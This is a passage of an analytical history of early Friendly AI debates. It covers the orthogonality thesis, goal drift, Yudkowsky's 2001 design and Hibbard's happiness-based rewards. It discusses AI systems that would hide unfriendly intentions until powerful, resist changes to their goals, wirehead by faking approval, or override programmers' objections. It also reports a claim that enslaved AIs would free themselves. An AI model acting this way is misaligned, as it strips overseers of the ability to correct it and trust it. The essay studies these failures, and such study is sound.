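The wager's weak point is its second term, which gives every action a value of zero if objective morality does not exist. Fabulich (1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that this assumes only objective value counts. Yudkowsky's system treated "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" as the only two possibilities, but Fabulich said that a goal can have value to one person and nobody else. Anyone who wants to live has a reason to avoid a lethal AI whether or not the universe has a purpose, so the case that Yudkowsky valued at zero still matters.

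Dan Fabulich (1998) had earlier questioned whether a superintelligence would find the answer even if one existed: "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." A better reasoner still has to start from some assumptions and might find only what follows from them.

Bostrom argued that humans already know some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He said that if it is also good for people now alive to survive, humans should weigh that when deciding how hard to push for the Singularity. He was fairly sure that waiting a year would be right if it greatly improved everyone's chance of survival.

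Yudkowsky would say only that there was at least a 90 per cent probability that such torture is "not right". He argued that if human survival is morally important, a superintelligence will see this for itself. He admitted there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but wrote, "I don't see any way of finding this out short of trying it". Trying it is a poor way to find out if failure would kill everyone.

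### Park benches

Bostrom objected mainly to the third premise. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but not that it would necessarily be motivated to act on that knowledge. He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked.

He had made the same point earlier in 1998, in his comment on Vinge. He wrote that unless someone makes a serious mistake, a superintelligence will have its creators' values and will not change the most fundamental of them. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Such a machine might understand ethics perfectly well, but it would have no reason to put ethics ahead of making benches.

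At the time, Bostrom used the example to show that the future might be predictable, since anyone who knew the values of the first superintelligence's creators could work out roughly what it would do with the universe. He did not present the bench-maker as a likely danger because he found it "hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" one.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) argued against building a concern for human survival into AI. He asked Bostrom to define "human" and warned that if the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, a fate he thought worse than a quick death. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead, and told Bostrom it was immoral to make sure the AI would be kind to humans.

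A day later Bostrom (1998) explained that his proposal was to define a moral system that greatly values human survival, then give the machine a strong desire to live by it. He thought safeguards could reduce the risk of a bad definition, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He also argued that sparing humans would be a form of moral insurance, since the universe has enough resources to spare some for them, and destroying human life would be a catastrophe if it turned out to have great moral value. He added that people should do this even if it was slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive".

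Bostrom was right that knowing about a value does not create a desire to serve it. Yudkowsky was also right that a machine that keeps its goals will keep any mistakes in them, and a democratic override only helps if the programmers have correctly defined who may vote and what counts as a vote.

### Paperclips

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* used the example to warn that a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips would convert first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. In 1998 he had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, but by 2003 he thought a well-meaning team might do it by designing its goals incorrectly.

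The paper does not dispute the first two premises of the optimistic argument. Bostrom wrote that if ethical questions have answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence would answer them better than humans. He denied only that it would care about the answers. He also concluded that a machine that begins with a friendly top goal will not deliberately get rid of it, because doing so would be an unfriendly act.

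Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physical machines. This argument refutes the claim that high intelligence guarantees goodness, but it does not show how likely the machines people actually build are to have bad goals.

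A weaker form of optimism is still possible. If human values are too complex for programmers to write down, a machine will have to learn its final goals, and reasoning about them might lead it towards ethics. But the programmers still have to decide what counts as learning them correctly, and a mistake there could be as serious as a mistake in the goals themselves.

### Human motives in machines

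Yudkowsky and Bostrom both warned against assuming that machines would have human motives. In September 1998 Rob Harris asked on the list why anyone expected an AI to behave like a human whom its builders must keep in check, since a program has no desires unless someone gives it some. Yudkowsky agreed enthusiastically. He said that writers portray AIs as repressed humans, and so expect them to rebel, because they have no other comparison for something without emotions. Bostrom wrote in his comment on Vinge that a tendency to revolt is at most a law of human psychology.

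The warning removes one reason for fear, but it also weakens the third premise. Yudkowsky had supported that premise partly by citing intelligent people, including himself, who replace the goals evolution gave them with goals of their own. But these people already want their lives to make sense, or want to be good, and a machine may have neither desire.

As the paperclip maker example shows, an AI may harm people without hatred or ambition, because they are in the way of another goal. Harris's conclusion that people are safe as long as nobody programs an AI to take over the world therefore doesn't follow.

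### Drift and selection

In January 2001 Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy, because they would not have evolved by fighting for food and mates. But Goertzel (2001) thought that even AIs whose programmers made them warm and friendly might eventually become indifferent to humans.

Yudkowsky asked Goertzel why AIs would drift away from friendliness ("What forces create this attractor?"). He suspected Goertzel of imagining a vicious struggle in which AIs ate one another and the friendly ones died out. Goertzel instead thought that most AIs would find other AIs more interesting than humans, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals. They would want to succeed among their own kind and to create knowledge. Friendliness would remain one of their goals, but they would gradually give it less weight until it might be "number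 5,347" on the list.

This explanation relies on a human social motive that an AI would not necessarily have. Goertzel's other explanation, selection, doesn't depend on human psychology. Computing resources are limited, and AIs that copy themselves or expand will compete for them even if they aren't hostile to one another. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, which breed programs by copying and varying the successful ones, a population's starting point had made little difference to its final state. If there are more ways to be indifferent to humans than to be friendly to them, random change will favour indifference.

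Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky in 1998 that AIs would evolve, which leads to the same worry. If values are part of an AI's design, the values that help it spread will become common, whatever its builders intended. Leitl, who also thought of AIs as evolving populations, took a similar view.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution requires imperfect copying. He argued that a Friendly AI might see no reason to copy itself, and that if it did make copies, it would not let them lose their friendliness. Goertzel answered that an AI might test a risky improvement on a clone first, deliberately creating an imperfect copy. He expected the first AIs able to reproduce without human help to protect their friendliness, but doubted that "the 99'th generation" still would.

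If each generation of AI has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its friendliness intact, the chance that friendliness survives 99 generations is 0.99^99, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per generation, it is about 91 per cent. Goertzel's argument that friendliness may not last is therefore reasonable if errors are independent and nobody corrects them, but much weaker if each AI can check its successors against the original goal.

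The selection argument also requires many competing AIs. In a soft takeoff, companies with different aims would probably build them. If one AI overtakes everyone else within weeks, it has no competitors, and its values depend on its design.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (September 1998), Yudkowsky called his early vision "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". Three months later, he wrote that he had been happy with his prediction that the Powers would be ethical until he admitted that he "had no idea what 'ethical' meant" (Yudkowsky 1998). He still thought that trying to control the Singularity would make things worse.

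In March 1999 Yudkowsky separated his goal design from objective morality, partly in response to objections like Fabulich's. The AI now had to assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" after that phrase. He had not abandoned the idea of objective morality, however, and in September he still wanted "to serve the ultimate good" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *Dreams of Transcendence*).

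Yudkowsky was defending a design for friendliness by January 2001, when he argued with Goertzel. *Creating Friendly AI*, which followed in June, treats benevolence as something programmers have to build. A year later, answering a question on SL4, he explained that he based friendliness on what individuals want because, without an objective morality, people may legitimately disagree even about the value of life, truth and joy. He added that his design could also handle an objective morality.

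In 2008 Yudkowsky told the story again in a series of essays on *Overcoming Bias*. By his account, he began to change his mind in 2000, when he asked whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project, and he wanted one that everybody could support. He began to design a morality for an AI as a contingency plan in case life is meaningless, a possibility he had previously cancelled out of his reasoning. Working on the plan taught him how much could go wrong, and by about 2003 he had abandoned the original argument. He concluded that his original project would have destroyed the world if it had worked.

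The essays and the old posts don't fully agree. The essays describe Yudkowsky as much the same in 2000 as in 1997, but the posts show that he had lost his confidence about the fate of humans by late 1998 and had changed his goal design by early 1999. The two agree better on the later years. The 2001 posts read as if he had fully changed his mind, but the bracketed remark from 2002 supports his later claim that he was still keeping objective morality in reserve.

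*Morality as Fixed Computation* gives a different starting point for Yudkowsky's mature view of morality. If programmers managed to give an AI the rule "Do what I want", the AI might change the person so that they strongly wanted something easy to make, and then produce a great deal of it. Yudkowsky concluded that morality cannot just mean whatever people want at the time. This account is compatible with the story about 2000, but it suggests that his change of view came more from an engineering problem than from a dispute over the meaning of life.

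### The debate in January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI again online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account of the event by a writer who calls himself firmly pro-AI.

Yudkowsky argued that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and used the paperclip maker to explain that an AI can kill people without hating them. He now considers Friendly AI a failed project because nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's large language models. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke its rules. Max More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, since everyone is dying of old age and advanced AI might help.

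Vita-More remarked that the four participants had known one another for decades and were still not aligned. The Mindplex article takes this as a sign that people can live with some misalignment between minds. The comparison is weak, because none of the four could overpower everyone else. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have invented the paperclip example, which Bostrom made famous. The article attributes no general position on AI risk to Sandberg. It reports that the other participants collectively preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety.

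The writer also argues that AIs will find ways to free themselves if people treat them as slaves, and that people should compromise with them through trade and concessions. This assumes that a machine will resent servitude, the kind of assumption that Harris, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had criticised in 1998. More also points to the people now dying, as Yudkowsky had on the old list when he mentioned the 150,000 deaths a day while arguing against delay.

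## How a Friendly AI was supposed to be designed

By the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky believed that programmers would have to build benevolence into an AI, and he had written a book-length account of how they might do it. He circulated a draft for comment on 18 April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He had planned it the previous September as a small addition to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but it had grown to twice the length of everything else in that work. The Singularity Institute launched version 1.0, *Creating Friendly AI*, on 15 June. It served as background to the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, which recommended features that projects might soon need to keep their early systems compatible with later ones.

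Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits people and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world and however intelligent it later becomes. He divided the work of building one into problems of content, acquisition and structure. The content problem is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, the acquisition problem is getting it to learn what is Friendly, and the structure problem is getting it to want to learn this.

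He assumed, roughly, that the content should be respect for what each individual wants, but he wrote little about it. He thought programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes about content, so he put most of his effort into designing an AI that would find and repair them. He thought acquisition might be the hardest problem. But nobody could build an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous without first solving the general problem of learning, so he expected that work to get done anyway.

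He also wanted designers to be conservative in the engineer's sense. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative engineer designs the bridge for ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Designers of Friendly AI were likewise to plan for a takeoff within hours or weeks, faulty hardware, and programmers who make fundamental philosophical errors. A design that could handle all this should also work for an AI that only runs a city's traffic lights.

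### Why fixed rules would not hold

Isaac Asimov's science fiction gave robots built-in laws, the first of which forbade them to harm a human being. In one story, an expert explains that removing this law would make a robot's brain completely unstable. Yudkowsky called the idea "a pipe dream". He argued that an intelligent program can combine its concepts into any thought, including an unfriendly one, just as people can easily form an unfriendly sentence in any human language.

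Yudkowsky's main objection concerned self-modification. Programmers could write special code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. But once the AI could examine its own beliefs, it would find that nothing supported this one and remove it. It would also remove a rule against harming people if it had no reason of its own to keep it. The programmers could add a second rule to protect the first and a third to protect the second, but every gain in the AI's intelligence would then threaten all of these rules. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

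He contrasted the green sky with a sorting routine. If someone replaces an AI's fast routine with a slow one, the AI will restore the fast one as soon as it notices, because it wants to work efficiently. He wanted an AI that would restore its own Friendliness in the same way.

Much of the non-technical discussion of Friendly AI consisted of carefully worded commands and ingenious ways for an AI to misread them. Yudkowsky traced this habit to old stories about wishes. A resentful djinn deliberately picks the reading that hurts the wisher, while a golem digs a ditch ten miles long because it doesn't understand what its maker wanted. But people interpret their own intentions correctly. Nobody who decides to cross a street worries about misreading the decision and paving the street over. He therefore wanted programmers to reproduce in the AI whatever had produced their wish, instead of giving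 it the wish as an order.

This is also why he rejected what he called the adversarial attitude, in which designers keep adding safeguards against a machine they expect to rebel. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", he wrote, and he advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

The argument depends on the AI being able to read and rewrite all of itself. Yudkowsky accepted that a simpler method, sealing off the code that handles goals, would probably work in the early stages of any AI. A system that cannot edit its own goals may stay at that stage for a long time, and external safeguards are more useful there than his rhetoric suggests.

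### A single supergoal

An AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal only because it expects the subgoal to lead to a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's design, the only supergoal is Friendliness. Every other goal, including greater intelligence, has value only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to Friendliness. He stressed that Friendliness does not overrule other goals, because a goal that does not lead to Friendliness has no value in the first place.

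The rule for choosing an action is ordinary expected value:

value of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome).

Subgoals don't appear in this formula. They are shortcuts for a mind that cannot work out every consequence of every action. A subgoal has value only if a chain of predictions connects it to a goal, and the chain can fail. Skipping lunch usually gives a worker more time, and more time usually means better work, but skipping lunch may still never improve the work. An AI that notices this will see no value in skipping lunch.

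Yudkowsky's own example is an AI with a camera, a microphone and a monitor, alone in a room on a stormy night. For some reason it wants a loud noise. It notices that flashes of light come shortly before loud noises, and concludes with 80 per cent confidence that flashes cause them about 95 per cent of the time. It can make a flash with its monitor. If a noise is worth 100 and a flash costs 1, then flashing the monitor is worth about

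0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75.

The AI flashes the monitor and detects no sound. Silence was very unlikely if the theory was right and certain if it was wrong, so the AI's confidence in the theory falls from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent, and another flash is worth about 15. After a second silence, its confidence is about 1 per cent, the value of a flash drops just below zero, and it stops. The AI needs no equivalent of pain or frustration to learn from failure. A cruder program that assigned value to anything associated with noise would keep flashing its monitor despite the silence.

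Some people worried that an AI like this would be too calculating to explore for the sake of exploring. Yudkowsky replied that programmers could truthfully tell it that curiosity is rarely useful but occasionally enormously useful. If the AI is 98 per cent sure that one attempt in a thousand succeeds, its confidence drops to 90 per cent only after 1,694 failures in a row, and to 10 per cent only after more than 6,000.

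The single supergoal also rules out making self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value than Friendliness. Programmers might want to do this so that a young AI concentrates on improving itself instead of helping the people around it. Yudkowsky told them to ask why they wanted that focus. Their reason is presumably that a more capable Friendly AI will do more good later, and if they give the AI that reason, it will arrive at the same priorities without a second supergoal.

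### Programmers' statements as evidence

A young AI would not be able to see for itself why curiosity is useful, so the programmers would have to tell it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat such a statement as evidence, like anything else it observes, rather than as a command. It should ask how likely the programmers would be to type the statement if it were false.

He worked this out for an AI that starts with only a 10 per cent belief that curiosity leads to discoveries. It considers 100,000 ways the world might be:

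| | Programmer says curiosity works | Programmer says it doesn't | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity works (10,000) | 9,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Curiosity doesn't work (90,000) | 9 | 72,000 | 17,991 |

If the programmer says that curiosity works, the AI must be in one of the 9,009 worlds in the first column of figures. Curiosity works in 9,000 of these, so the AI's belief rises from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the numbers "out of a hat", but he had chosen their proportions deliberately. The statement is convincing because the AI thinks programmers almost never say curiosity works when it doesn't. If it thought they said so in 9,000 of the 90,000 worlds where curiosity doesn't work, instead of 9, the statement would raise its belief only to 50 per cent.

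Yudkowsky thought programmers had to be honest with the AI. If they were nervous and labelled their statements 99 per cent certain when they were really 80 per cent certain, the AI would eventually notice that one in five was wrong. It would then read "99 per cent" as 80, and exaggerating would not make it take them more seriously. He also thought it proper for a young AI to note privately that it believed a correction was mistaken, while going along with it for the time being.

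He extended this treatment from facts to the supergoal itself and called the approach external reference semantics. The programmers write a description of Friendliness, and the AI treats it as evidence about what its supergoal should be. The AI tries to serve whatever the description refers to, which the programmers may have described badly. It therefore has no reason to resist corrections to the description, because they make it more accurate.

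An illustration with invented numbers shows how this affects a decision. An AI is considering an action that has a 0.8 chance of being what the programmers meant, in which case it is worth +10. There is a 0.2 chance that the action would be a grave error, worth −100. The expected value of acting is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = 8 − 20 = −12.

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the AI should not act yet, even though it is probably right. It should ask first. If asking costs 1 and the programmers always answer correctly, the AI acts only when the action is right, and asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. With these values, the AI should keep asking until it is more than 99 per cent sure that it has understood. An AI that was certain of its supergoal from the start might still ask about facts, but it would never ask whether that goal was right.

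The calculation depends on the AI estimating its own uncertainty accurately. An AI that is wrongly 99.5 per cent sure will go ahead without asking. Yudkowsky also pointed out "an unfortunate circularity" in that the AI is told how reliable the programmers are by the programmers themselves. It can test what they say against experience, but if it starts out convinced that their statements are worthless, no reassurance from them will help.

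### Mistakes in the design

The AI can correct what the programmers tell it, but the programmers also wrote the code that does the correcting. Yudkowsky's answer was causal validity semantics, which the April draft calls "causal rewrite semantics". It requires the AI to treat its own code as evidence too, with each line showing only that a programmer once thought the AI should have it.

Yudkowsky argued that a rule in an AI's code can be no more valid than whatever caused it to be there. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source code, in his example, achieves no more than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the console. If the AI would not find the typed message a good enough reason to eat ice cream, it will not find the code a good enough reason either. Similarly, an AI that traces a line of code back to a typing error has no reason to keep it, but it should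 keep a line that expresses something the programmers thought about and still endorse.

The weak point is that the AI has to judge its code by standards that also came from the programmers. Yudkowsky conceded that some of this circularity might be impossible to remove. He required the goal system as a whole to pass its own examination, and he argued that an AI designed to examine itself would have no motive to judge human work leniently. This self-examination should catch mistakes that conflict with the rest of the design, but it could miss a mistake in the standards themselves, since the AI would use those same standards to look for mistakes.

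Yudkowsky's account of moral reasoning, which he called shaper and anchor semantics, was meant to supply better standards. He observed that people choose between moralities as they grow up, and that they are drawn towards qualities such as consistency, an absence of obvious bias, and factual accuracy. Forces of this sort shape a philosophy. If an AI learns them along with particular moral conclusions, it can work out where its programmers went wrong by their own standards. The programmers' motives also matter, because anything in the supergoal that a programmer is secretly ashamed of conflicts with what the programmers have told the AI about good ways to make decisions. Anchors hold particular judgements in place. Yudkowsky suggested using a negative anchor to mark some morally bad actions that a young AI cannot yet recognise as bad.

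He imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Each faction treats its choice as a moral principle, but both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that learned their reasons, and not just their conclusions, could count accidents to find out which side is safer instead of having to join a faction.

Few real moral disputes are as easy to break down. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he said he couldn't think of an interesting issue that people had argued in purely practical terms. People who all love consistency and dislike bias still reach different moralities. The whole scheme depends on whether an AI that reasoned this way would reach conclusions its programmers could accept.

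### Rules that an AI has a reason to keep

Yudkowsky rejected Asimov's laws, but he wanted a young AI to follow a few rules without exceptions, which he called ethical injunctions. An AI should have an injunction wherever it is more likely to break the rule by mistake than for a good reason. His main example was "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." Unlike an Asimov law, this rule is a subgoal, and the AI can understand the argument for it.

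In this argument, the AI imagines a future version of itself and knows only that this version believes it ought to hide something from the programmers. The programmers may be about to make a terrible mistake that justifies the concealment, but it is more likely that the future AI's goals have gone wrong, which would also be the greater disaster. The future AI's reasoning might look the same to itself in both cases, so its confidence can't show which case it is in. The present AI should therefore want a safeguard that prevents all concealment, even in the rare cases where it is justified, and should help the programmers build one.

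Yudkowsky thought the AI would agree to safeguards because it would judge itself as it would judge any other new and untested AI. Humans automatically substitute themselves for the speaker. If John Doe announces that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", Sally Smith hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. Yudkowsky expected an AI that doesn't make this substitution to conclude that safeguards are sensible. He called the resulting agreement between programmers and AI "unity of will".

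He based this on the claim that humans favour themselves because they evolved to, and that such complicated instincts do not appear by accident in source code. This is reasonable for a program that people write by hand, but it is a much weaker assurance for large language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up human ways of reasoning that nobody chose to put there.

A rule without exceptions also has to end at some point, because a mature superintelligence might have good reasons to keep a secret. But a young AI that decides it is mature enough to ignore the rule has probably gone wrong, like a person who thinks they are too virtuous to be corrupted by power. Yudkowsky considered an exception for an AI with transhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe, since an AI would not be tempted to overrate itself merely because the rule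 was inconvenient.

He acknowledged that an injunction could do little alone, because an AI that had stopped being Friendly would ignore it and one that was still Friendly might not need it. An injunction is useful because it lets a still-Friendly AI and its programmers prepare together for a later version that is not Friendly.

The most concrete of these preparations was a "flight recorder". If the hardware is fully deterministic, and a device that the AI cannot tamper with records every input and its exact timing, people can later reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI that turns against its programmers will probably pretend to be Friendly until it is powerful enough to stop. But it has to form the intention to hide before it hides anything. With a recorder, people can search for that moment for as long as they like, using tools that did not exist when it happened. Yudkowsky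 expected recorders to be very expensive, and they would have to run from the earliest version of the AI that could change its own code.

### Testing the AI's judgement

If programmers build an AI to handle the problems they foresee and it handles them, they have learned little about how it will cope with a surprise. Yudkowsky pointed out that his own philosophy had several times collapsed to the roots and that he had remained an altruist. He wanted at least as much confidence in an AI, and proposed to get it through "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI solves old problems again under a handicap:

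1. The AI takes a problem it has already solved, or one its designers solved for it in advance.
2. It suppresses the knowledge that made the problem easy.
3. It works out what it would have done without that knowledge.
4. If it would have failed, it looks for a general method that would have succeeded, and adopts it. The method must not contain more advance knowledge of the answer than a human had when first solving the problem.

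Harder rounds would add simulated hardware faults, false information about facts and ethics, and even "an instinct to kill and destroy". An AI that stayed Friendly through all this would be very robust. But running a copy with murderous instincts creates a hostile AI, and enclosing it in restricted software puts only one small barrier in its way.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was "not quite sure" how to get around this. His best idea was a "shadowself", a set of imagined thoughts that the real AI can watch one by one and stop at any time, but that cannot observe the real AI. He wanted two layers of protection, one for problems twice as bad as anyone expected and one for problems ten times as bad. If the weaker layer failed even once, he thought the project should abandon the tournaments, perhaps permanently.

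The tests also rely on the AI to report its own imagined behaviour, so they can strengthen an AI that is honestly trying to be Friendly but give little protection against one that is pretending. Programmers would still need the flight recorder or something like it to tell the two apart.

### Wireheading

Yudkowsky used "wireheading" for a failure in which an AI comes to value an internal indicator rather than the thing it was supposed to measure. The name comes from the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. A heuristic in Lenat's EURISKO had already done something similar by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguards he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. Another heuristic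 rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and began deleting them, but luckily it deleted itself early on.

As a defence, the AI in Yudkowsky's design judges a change to its own goals like any other action. Suppose it has recorded a 90 per cent chance that a certain subgoal will lead to Friendliness. If it changed the number to 100 per cent, it would put more effort into the subgoal. But the whole AI, rather than the subgoal, decides whether to change the number, based on whether doing so would make the world Friendlier. It predicts that the extra effort would be taken from better plans, so it leaves the number unchanged.

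A young AI cannot make such predictions, so Yudkowsky wanted its programmers to tell it that any change to its goal system is probably very harmful. This is in effect Lenat's ban, but the AI holds it as a belief and can relax it as it gets better at predicting what a particular change would do.

This is a good answer for an AI whose supergoal refers to the outside world, but it doesn't explain how programmers can be sure that the supergoal does. If an AI learns about Friendliness from typed approval, its early experience fits "what the programmers approve of" and "the words of approval on the keyboard input" equally well. An AI that learned the second goal would see nothing wrong with typing the words itself. The problem is at least as serious for Hibbard's rival proposal, in which machines would learn their values from human reactions.

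### When a subgoal displaces its supergoal

List members most often raised a different failure, which Yudkowsky called a "subgoal stomp". For example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI needs more computing power, so it turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. In Marvin Minsky's version, an AI working on another unsolved problem, the Goldbach Conjecture, wipes people out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky reported this to the Extropians list in October 2000, after Minsky had attended his talk on Friendly AI, and complained that Minsky hadn't got very far.

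Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would want the proof only because a person had asked for it. Killing that person would defeat the purpose, so the plan contains a plain error, like putting on shoes before socks but on a larger scale. The AI could make this error if it failed to think far enough ahead. It cannot examine every consequence of every action, so it needs a quick way to tell which actions deserve more thought. People easily recognize that dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window calls for more care than opening a bottle of Coke. For an AI, Yudkowsky suggested simple checks such as how many grams of matter an action affects, which would flag a plan involving the entire solar system.

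He also expected early mistakes to give warning of serious failures, because an AI with poor foresight would make a hundred harmless mistakes before one that damaged its Friendliness, and several dozen obvious failures of that kind before one that nobody noticed. The exception, which he called the "Nightmare Scenario", was an innocent error that wrecked the goals of an AI not yet advanced enough to detect the error but already able to conceal the result.

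The other way to cause the catastrophe is to make the proof a supergoal. The AI then never learns that its programmers wanted the proof for human purposes, or that they didn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". Bostrom had once felt much the same about his park-bench maker, but he later thought a well-meaning team might make such a mistake, and this later view is more convincing. Developers need not be stupid to train a system to maximise a score, yet when they do, they leave out most of their reasons for wanting a high score.

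### Doubts about the design

Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", and Drexler credited the institute with beginning to fill one of the largest gaps in the picture of humanity's future. The institute printed both remarks at the front of the document, so they are weak evidence of how other readers received it. Before the draft appeared, Broderick guessed that established AI researchers would find such work premature, like designers of horse-drawn buggies fitting windshields to withstand the sound barrier, though he added that this was not his own view. Yudkowsky answered, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy...", implying that the comparison overlooked AI's ability to improve itself.

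Despite his praise, Goertzel still doubted that Friendliness would last. He had told Yudkowsky in January that it might fade over many generations of AIs. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a screening procedure in response. Before a changed copy runs, the existing AIs check it once with a tenth of their computing capacity and again with all of it. Most harmful changes should be easy to spot, so if the first check never misses anything, the second probably hasn't either. If the first check ever does miss something, the AIs should stop making copies this way. This makes slow, unnoticed drift less likely, provided the checking AIs have not drifted themselves. Yudkowsky still considered evolution an unsafe way to build AIs, and his first advice was not to use it.

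The doubt that anyone could implement the design was harder to answer. The design assumes a seed AI that can already represent its programmers, their beliefs about it, and its own possible future errors, and nobody knew how to build one. Yudkowsky offered neither a working system nor proofs. He thought, for instance, that his method of learning from failed actions would stay consistent when an AI reflected on it, but wrote "I can't be bothered to prove this result" and invited readers to try.

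By the debate of January 2026 he regarded Friendly AI as a failed project, because nobody can inspect the inner workings of large language models. The 2001 design depended on such inspection. Programmers were supposed to observe the AI, form a correct picture of its idea of Friendliness, compare that with their own, and make a change whose effect they could predict. If they cannot read the AI's idea of Friendliness, they cannot take the second step. Yudkowsky had told designers to assume that an AI could hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. He proposed building an AI that would not want to hide them, but programmers would still have to inspect it to find out whether it did.

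Some of the design's problems have outlasted it, including how to build an AI that does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down. AI safety researchers now call such an AI "corrigible". Yudkowsky saw in 2001 why resistance is likely. He listed "convergent subgoals", which are useful for almost any supergoal, and warned that one of them is preserving the goals an AI already has. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to resist a change to that goal, because it will expect the change to result in fewer paperclips.

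His solution was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal, so that it would welcome correction as information. In the earlier illustration, the AI gains by asking when it is 80 per cent confident, but above 99 per cent it gains by acting without asking. If the programmers object anyway, it will stop if it thinks they almost never object by mistake, even if it was very confident before, but it will carry on if it has come to trust its own judgement more than theirs. Carrying on is what its designers wanted if its judgement is better, but if it has learned the wrong thing, it will ignore them when it most needs correction.

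## Whether values should be learned from human reactions

Yudkowsky's design gave an AI a description of Friendliness and left it to work out what the description meant. Hibbard objected that a machine has to learn a great deal before it can understand any description, and that something has to guide that learning from the start. He proposed using the happiness of the people around the machine as that guide.

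### Happiness as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on the results. It then changes its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested supplying that number in two stages:

1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language.
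2. They wire the finished recogniser permanently into more complex machines. Happy people then raise a machine's reward, and unhappy people lower it.

The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and would treat a good prediction as a reward in itself. Hibbard called the resulting motive love. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and thought Kurzweil's estimate of thirty years was too optimistic.

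Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws, but he worried more about interpretation than self-modification, and pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002) argued that all sets of laws are ambiguous, so somebody has to judge how they apply. The laws protect nobody if the machine judges its own conduct, and the number and difficulty of the cases will overwhelm human judges. Hibbard held that a mind learns judgement and that what it learns depends on its rewards, so he wanted designers to concentrate on the rewards.

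This is a good argument against a list of rules. But "happiness" is also ambiguous, because the recogniser has to determine what counts as happy and who counts as a person.

Hibbard himself anticipated several problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values her children. A machine that enjoyed human company might force itself on people, so he proposed rewarding it for being with them only if they wanted it there. He also wanted it to have sane, well-meaning first teachers and no interests of its own except those that follow from serving people, such as predicting their happiness more accurately. He thought the recogniser itself "should not be difficult", and Yudkowsky attacked this part of the proposal.

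### Values before words

The two men argued at length on SL4 in May 2003. Hibbard objected that only an AI with a deep knowledge of human minds could work out what the definition of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI* required. Until an AI had that knowledge, the document left the programmers to choose the values that would guide its learning. Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded the point. He called his theory "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI.

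On 26 May Hibbard explained why he preferred something as crude as a smile to a phrase like "universal altruism". Nobody can reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, unless the word "horse" is connected to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. Similarly, "universal altruism" means nothing to a machine that has not yet learned language, and the machine needs values in order to learn language. He argued that engineers could build a recogniser for happy faces with the technology of the time or soon after. Using happy faces would also keep humans "in the loop", because the machine's values would change as people's values did.

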